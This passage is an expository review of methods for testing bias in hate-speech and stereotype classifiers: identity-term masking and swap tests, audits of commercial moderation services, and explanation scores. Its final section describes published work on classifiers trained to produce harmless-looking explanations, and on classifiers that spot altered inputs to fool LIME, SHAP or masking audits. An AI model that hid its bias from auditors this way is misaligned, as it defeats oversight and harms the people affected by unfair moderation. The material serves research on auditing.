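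Nearly all this work is on English. For *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compiled 85 Dutch identity terms, because a translated American list would miss groups that matter in the Netherlands, such as Moroccans. They inserted the terms into 34 short templates, half of them harmless ("hug …") and half toxic ("destroy …"), and ran a classifier based on the Dutch language model BERTje. They measured the gap as the average difference in the predicted label between two versions of a sentence.

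They then retrained the classifier in four ways on posts with swapped identity terms. The table shows the gaps for the best of the four, which used GPT-2 to select plausible swaps.

| Type of term | Harmless, before | Harmless, after | Toxic, before | Toxic, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexuality | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Religion | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Nationality | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
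| Skin colour | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Before retraining, the label of a harmless sentence often depended on which religion or nationality it named, but rarely on which gender. Retraining removed this dependence in harmless sentences but increased it in toxic ones, except for skin colour. Bauer and colleagues call the increase counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic swapped sentences added noise to the training data.

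A simpler explanation is that retraining made this classifier less likely to flag anything, as its results on real posts suggest. The share of offensive posts it caught fell from 91% to 81%, while the share of acceptable posts it recognised rose from 72% to 83%. The gap is zero on harmless sentences if a classifier flags none of them, and zero on toxic sentences if it flags them all, however the identity terms affect its scores. Toxic sentences that this classifier once flagged for every group may now score near the threshold, where the group's name decides the label. The scores would show whether this happened, but the gap is calculated only from labels.

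Dutch grammar also adds some noise. Dutch has separate noun and adjective forms for many nationalities, and a template with one slot can't fit both, so some of the sentences about nationality are ungrammatical.

### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues ran the broadest audit of commercial services, sending over five million queries to five of them between March and August 2024. Their test of swapping minority and dominant groups covered about 35,000 sentence pairs, most from templates and the rest from real posts.

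Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores of all five services, but the size of the increase varied greatly between words. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, but the broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. Terms for women and Black people had fairly small effects. Terms for Latin American people usually lowered the score compared with "white". OpenAI's service had the least bias overall.

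The audit's SHAP analysis is similar to a masking test because it replaced words with a mask symbol. Of the 50 words or groups of similar words that contributed most to the false positives of Google's service, 26 were identity terms. For OpenAI's service, "gay", "muslim" and "jews" ranked near the top. The analysis covered only texts that a service had misclassified, so it helps to explain the errors but doesn't show how strongly the terms affect ordinary comments.

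Google's service also shows how a swap test can miss a problem. It did about as badly as guessing on texts about Muslims, so Hartmann and colleagues expected swapping the word "Muslim" to have a large effect, but it did not. They suspect that related words such as "Islam", which the swap left in place, caused the false positives. A masking test that used the same short list of identity terms would have missed the problem too.

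These figures describe the services as they were in 2024, and the companies may have changed them since. Buyers also can't assume that one system's results apply to another. Wang and Song cite a 2025 comparison by Fasching and Lelkes in which systems based on language models labeled the same texts differently, with the differences concentrated on particular groups.

### Religion, gender and national origin

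These studies used different statistics, so their figures can't be ranked together, but they can be compared on whether a term raises or lowers scores. Terms for Muslims tend to raise scores, as they did in all five classifiers that Jin and colleagues tested and in Amazon's moderation service. The resulting errors are mostly false positives, and classifiers catch nearly all explicit hate against Muslims.

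The pattern is reversed for gender. Gender terms changed the Dutch classifier's label on harmless sentences far less often than religious terms did, and in the other studies the typical error is missed abuse of women. This may be partly because "woman" appears in all kinds of ordinary text, so classifiers learn only a weak link between the word and hate. A large mask effect for "Muslims" and a small one for "women" therefore doesn't show that a classifier treats women better. Shrinking every group's effect towards zero would probably help Muslims who post harmless comments but not women who receive abuse.

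Terms for national origin do not shift classifier scores in one consistent direction. Perspective scored "Tamilian" far above "Californian", the commercial services often scored Latin American terms below "white", and several classifiers missed much of the hate against immigrants. An average over nationalities hides these differences. Immigration status is also a separate characteristic from national origin, as Hy4 Preview's response to the definition showed.

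### Bias and stereotype classifiers

A large mask effect is often desirable in a stereotype classifier. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, define a stereotype by its target group, an attribute, the relation between them, and the society in which people hold the belief. Under this definition, removing the group removes the stereotype. For example, changing "Women are bad drivers" to "People are bad drivers" leaves a complaint but no stereotype.

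Masking is still useful if the tester also includes neutral sentences that name a group. The examples below are invented.

| Original sentence | Masked sentence | Correct labels | Sign of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women are bad drivers. | People are bad drivers. | Stereotype, then no stereotype | The label stays "stereotype", so the classifier ignores who the target is |
| A woman parked outside. | A person parked outside. | No stereotype in either | Only the original gets the label "stereotype", so naming the group is enough |

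A good classifier has a large mask effect in the first row and almost none in the second. An average over both kinds of sentence would be meaningless because it would depend on how many of each the tester included.

What replaces the identity term matters more for stereotypes than for toxicity. "[group] are bad drivers" is a generalisation, but whether it is a stereotype depends on the group and the society. Shejole and Bhattacharyya argue that a classifier can recognise generalisations about a group it has never encountered but can't determine whether people commonly believe them, so it should decline to answer. A tester who uses a placeholder therefore learns only whether the classifier recognises generalisations.

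Large masking tests of stereotype classifiers are hard to find, and *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls stereotype detection a rather new field. The closest is a swap test by Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*. Liu trained three models to score how stereotypical a sentence is, from −1 to 1, and applied them to 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in whether they name a disadvantaged or an advantaged group. Sentences about the disadvantaged group scored higher on average for seven of nine characteristics, including religion, gender and nationality, but not for age or social class.

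This does not prove that the models are biased. Many of the sentences express a stereotype about the disadvantaged group, and naming a different group removes the stereotype, so the score *should* fall. The test can't distinguish this correct response from an overreaction to the group's name. Some of the sentences were also in the training data.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya report that one existing detector labelled both "Man went to the mosque" and "Humans eat food" as stereotypes. The second sentence names no particular group. If a detector flags even that sentence, hiding a group's name may leave its label unchanged. The mask effect would then be zero, and the test would miss the fault.

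They blame the training data, which lacked neutral sentences that mention groups, and built a dataset that includes such sentences. On its test set, their best model reached an F1 of 0.90 for stereotypes, while two older detectors reached 0.43 and 0.50. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their model, which had trained on sentences of the same kind. They didn't mask the group names in the neutral sentences, so it is unknown how much the names themselves contributed to the older detectors' errors.

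## How well masking scores identify unfair predictions

A tester who masks identity terms in many comments would like the largest mask effects to identify the predictions that treat a group unfairly. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, which compares 16 variants of methods that score how much each word contributes to a prediction. Two of the variants use occlusion, which hides one token at a time and records the change in the output, so an identity term's occlusion score is a mask effect.

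The comments came from Civil Comments and a related Jigsaw dataset, and mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Wang and colleagues left out insulting references to the groups, since a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic. They tested fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and small language models (three to eight billion parameters) prompted for a yes-or-no answer.

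### Reliance and unfairness

Wang and colleagues call an identity term's score its "sensitive token reliance". If a comment contains several identity terms, they use the score with the largest absolute value.

They compare this with the comment's "individual unfairness", which comes from a swap test. Let f be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the original comment x, and let each x′ be a version that names one of the other groups. Then

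individual unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 0.70 probability of being toxic. The probability is 0.40 if the comment names Christians instead, 0.50 if it names Jews and 0.35 if the term is masked. The two swaps average 0.45, so individual unfairness is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Reliance is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Opposite changes cancel in individual unfairness because its formula averages them before taking the absolute value. If the probabilities were 0.90 for Christians and 0.50 for Jews, individual unfairness would be zero, although each swap changes the probability by 0.20.

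For each combination of group and predicted label, the researchers correlated reliance with individual unfairness across comments, then averaged the absolute values of these correlations. A method does well if it gives high scores to the comments where a swap would change the output most.

### What occlusion put in the term's place

Wang and colleagues calculated their occlusion scores with Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, but do not say what they replaced the hidden input with. Captum's occlusion function replaces it with zero by default.

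If the experiments kept this setting, the classifier received either a word whose internal values were all zero or the vocabulary entry numbered zero, which in BERT is the padding symbol. Both are poor choices, since zeroed values did much worse than the mask symbol in Hase and colleagues' comparison. The published results may therefore understate how well a careful masking test would do, at least for BERT.

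### Finding unfair predictions within one classifier

The table shows the correlations for comments about race in Civil Comments. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the network's internal values for a word change slightly. This gives hundreds of numbers per word, which the researchers combined into either an overall size or an average.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
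| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion was the best method for BERT and close to the best for Qwen3-4B. The leading methods also did well for gender and religion, and their correlations were statistically significant for nearly every combination of group and label. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods are effective at finding biased predictions.

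For BERT that seems right. For Qwen3-4B, a correlation of 0.27 means the mask effect accounts for only about 7% of the variation in individual unfairness. A tester could use the mask effect to decide which comments to read first, but not to declare any one prediction unfair.

The correlations were lowest for classifiers with little unfairness, such as those trained on extra copies of the comments with swapped identity terms. Wang and colleagues reasonably consider this less of a problem, because detecting unfairness matters less for these classifiers. But a developer who has already reduced the bias this way can't rely on mask effects to locate the bias that remains.

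The usual test of explanation methods hides the highest-ranked words and measures how far the prediction falls. Results on this test did not show how well a method identifies unfair predictions. Absolute occlusion scores did almost worst on it for BERT, yet had the highest correlation with unfairness. They probably did badly on the test because they rank words that lower the prediction alongside words that raise it, so hiding both kinds has little net effect. A tester checking a single identity term may need only the size of the effect.

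In a small study, the scores also helped people identify unfair predictions. Six annotators saw 48 comments with a score for each word and rated how much the classifier seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores and 0.34 when they saw signed ones. Four of the six said the absolute scores were more helpful.

### Why some agreement was inevitable

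This study uses a swap test to evaluate the masking scores, and both effects are calculated from the original score, s. The mask effect is s − m, where m is the score with the identity term masked, and the swap effect is s − s′, where s′ is the score with the other group's name. If s happens to be unusually high, both effects are large.

This alone can produce a correlation. Suppose a classifier's scores vary only at random, with s, m and s′ independent and normally distributed with the same mean and variance. The correlation between the two effects is then 0.5, and the correlation between their absolute sizes is about 0.22. This would be true for any word, whether or not it names a group. Qwen3-4B's correlation of 0.26 for absolute occlusion scores is barely higher than 0.22, while BERT's 0.66 is far higher.

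Saturation probably adds to the agreement, because scores very close to 0 or 1 usually change little under either masking or swapping. Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race into two halves by the size of the gradient. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half, so the upper half contained 98% of the total. This suggests that the lower half consists mostly of predictions that no small edit would change. Picking the comments the classifier is least certain about might therefore find many of the same predictions, and would be a useful comparison for any masking test.

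High individual unfairness also does not necessarily mean harm. Swapping the race changed BERT's probability by only 3.17 percentage points on average, and swapping the gender by 0.66, so most swaps would not change the label. Some of the toxic comments may have asymmetric counterfactuals, for which the prediction should change, and leaving out slurs removes only the most obvious cases.

### Choosing the fairest classifier

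A company that has trained several classifiers might choose the one with the smallest mask effects. Wang and colleagues tested this way of choosing with seven versions of each fine-tuned classifier, one trained normally and six trained with different debiasing methods. For each language model, they compared four prompts. They ranked the candidates by average absolute reliance, measured on a few hundred validation comments, and checked the ranking against average individual unfairness on the test comments.

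No explanation method was consistently reliable, though occlusion, for example, ranked the Qwen3-4B prompts well for gender and religion. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments worked better, and for the language models it put all four prompts in the right order.

Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes a classifier's behavior and therefore its explanation scores. Scores from the same classifier can be compared with each other, but scores from two classifiers may be on different scales. In the invented example in the next table, classifier A lowers its score by an extra 0.10 whenever a text contains the mask symbol.

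| Classifier | Mask effects in three comments | Average | Swap effects in the same comments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.12, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.13 |

The mask effects rank the three comments correctly within each classifier, but they are misleading for comparing the two classifiers. A has the larger average mask effect, although B is less fair by the swap test. Masking a control word in the same comments would reveal the extra 0.10.

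There may be another reason why the two rankings disagree, and it counts less against masking. A debiased classifier, like the blind classifier that Garg and colleagues trained, may treat all groups alike and still change its score when any group is mentioned. Training on swapped copies cut BERT's average unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but its mask effects may have stayed large. Masking would then have detected a fault that the unfairness measure can't detect.

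Wang and colleagues also object that explanation scores often take more computing than the swap test. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it hid every token in turn. Masking only the identity terms takes two runs of the classifier, the same as a swap between two groups. The swap test is still the better choice for finding the classifier with the smallest differences between groups, because it measures those differences directly.

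### Differences in error rates

The researchers also tried to predict which classifiers would have the largest gaps in error rates between groups. They measured a gap by adding up each group's distance from the average rate, much as Dixon and colleagues did. They expected, for example, that a classifier that relied much more on one group's terms than on another's would also have a larger gap in accuracy. None of these predictions did better than chance.

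But the disparities measured directly on the validation comments failed too, so the problem may be the sample size rather than the explanation scores. Suppose 75 of 500 comments about each gender are toxic and the classifier misses half of them. The standard error of the gap between the two miss rates is then about 8 percentage points. The seven BERT classifiers had gender gaps of 3.5 to 12.0 points on the test comments, so a validation set of this size could hardly rank them.

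This leaves open whether mask effects can predict gaps in error rates. Balkır and colleagues found a close match between the sufficiency of a group's name and the rate of wrong flags, but their measure was designed to resemble that error, and they used templates instead of real comments.

### Penalising reliance during training

Explanation scores were more useful for training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the average reliance on identity terms, similar to the one in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. The occlusion version penalised the change in probability when all of a comment's identity terms were masked together.

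A very strong penalty can make the classifier useless, so each method was tested at five strengths, and the classifier with the best balance between accuracy and fairness on validation comments was kept. Most of the penalties made the rates of missed toxic comments more equal across racial, gender and religious groups, with little or no loss of accuracy.

One of the methods, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. With a penalty on the resulting scores, BERT's gap between Black and white people in the rate of missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points. But the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to more than 3 points, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

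These figures come from more than one classifier. The researchers chose the penalty separately for each fairness measure, so the classifier with the most equal miss rates may not be the one with the lowest individual unfairness. A developer has to choose one classifier, which may do worse on the other measures.

Combining a penalty with other debiasing methods reduced individual unfairness further, in several cases to 0.001 percentage points or less. Wang and colleagues call these results promising. However, they report no accuracy for the combined classifiers, and a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also have an individual unfairness of zero.

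### Detecting bias with only a few words

No list of identity terms is complete, so Wang and colleagues tested how much a short list would weaken the results. They calculated reliance only for the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness with a full list of 222 words per gender. The correlations between reliance and unfairness hardly changed, and a penalty on the pronouns alone reduced bias almost as well as one on the full list.

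Gender is the easiest case for such a test because a handful of pronouns accounts for much of the gendered language in English. No five words cover religions or nationalities nearly as well. A classifier can also rely on words that appear on neither list. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* describes a classifier trained not to react to "Muslim" that still wrongly labelled a statement hate speech because of the word "quran". The pronoun experiment could not reveal this kind of problem because it also used its full list as the standard of comparison.

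### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race to two judges, Qwen3-4B itself and OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, and asked each whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the answer. In another version, they asked the judge to list the five words that had influenced the answer most, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included an identity term.

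| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged (points) | Average unfairness if not flagged (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Upper half by gradient size | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, all cases in which it had classified the comment as toxic. These were less unfair than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions it did not flag were still nearly as unfair as the average.

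The explanation score clearly outperformed the two judge models, though the comparison was not quite even. The gradient method flagged half of all predictions, while GPT-OSS-120B flagged a tenth when asked directly. A fairer test would compare the 399 predictions GPT-OSS-120B flagged with the 399 that had the highest gradient scores. The judges were also asked about stereotypes but graded on the effect of swapping the group's name, which can be large without any stereotype. Both judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better. Still, running the classifier again with a different group's name directly shows how its prediction changes, which no judge can observe.

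### Classifiers trained to look fair

Earlier research had warned against trusting such scores at all, because developers can train a classifier to produce harmless-looking explanations. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this with attention, the weights that a network assigns to the words it combines. Their classifiers read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. During training, they added the penalty

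penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on gendered words)

Manipulating one type of network reduced its attention on gendered words from 50% to less than 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy fell to roughly 93% when the researchers hid the gendered words, so the network had evidently been using them. It could pass information from those words to neighbouring words before the attention weights were applied. Three graduate students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions but none of the manipulated network's.

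Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained networks with a penalty on the gradient for a sensitive feature such as gender. This fooled six other explanation methods at once, including LIME and SHAP, on data such as census and credit records. Before retraining, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people in the census data, and afterward it did so for almost nobody. Accuracy changed little, and the networks' unfairness didn't consistently fall.

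That result could mean that the networks hid their use of gender, or that they stopped using it and relied on correlated features instead. In the second case, the low scores would be accurate but would not prove that the networks were fair. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores age but rejects the only deserving young applicant and accepts both deserving older ones.

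Wang and colleagues checked whether their training penalties had kept the explanation methods from detecting bias. They repeated the correlation test on BERT classifiers trained with penalties for racial terms. Attention scores became much worse at finding unfair predictions, especially if the penalty had been on attention. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient size still worked. The researchers think their results differ from those of Dimanov and colleagues because the earlier team looked only at the size of the scores, not at whether larger scores went with more unfairness.

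This is encouraging but doesn't fully address the warning. Wang and colleagues chose their penalties to make classifiers fairer, whereas a dishonest developer would choose them to fool an auditor. If training shrinks every score to a tenth of its size, the correlation stays the same, but the classifier will pass an audit that only checks whether the average score is small.

Masking has a protection that attention lacks, because it depends only on the classifier's output. If two versions of a comment name groups a and b and have the same masked version, then

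|s(a) − s(b)| ≤ |s(a) − m| + |s(b) − m|

If masking either group's identity term changes the score by at most 0.03, swapping the groups can't change it by more than 0.06, no matter how the developer trained the classifier. The tester has to score both versions of the comment to get this guarantee, because masking only the original leaves the other group's effect unknown.

A biased classifier could still pass a masking test if it can detect the altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that made racist predictions on ordinary data while both methods gave innocuous explanations. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, so a classifier that can detect these can apply a harmless rule to them and a biased rule to real ones.

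A classifier that gives the same low score to any comment containing a mask symbol would defeat the comparison with control words. Suppose a biased classifier scores a comment about Muslims at 0.71, but scores any version with a mask symbol at 0.30. Masking "Muslims" lowers the score by 0.41, and so does masking the control word "teachers". The difference between the two drops is zero, so the tester would wrongly blame the whole drop on the symbol. Replacing "Muslims" with "people" is harder for the classifier to detect, because the result is an ordinary sentence.
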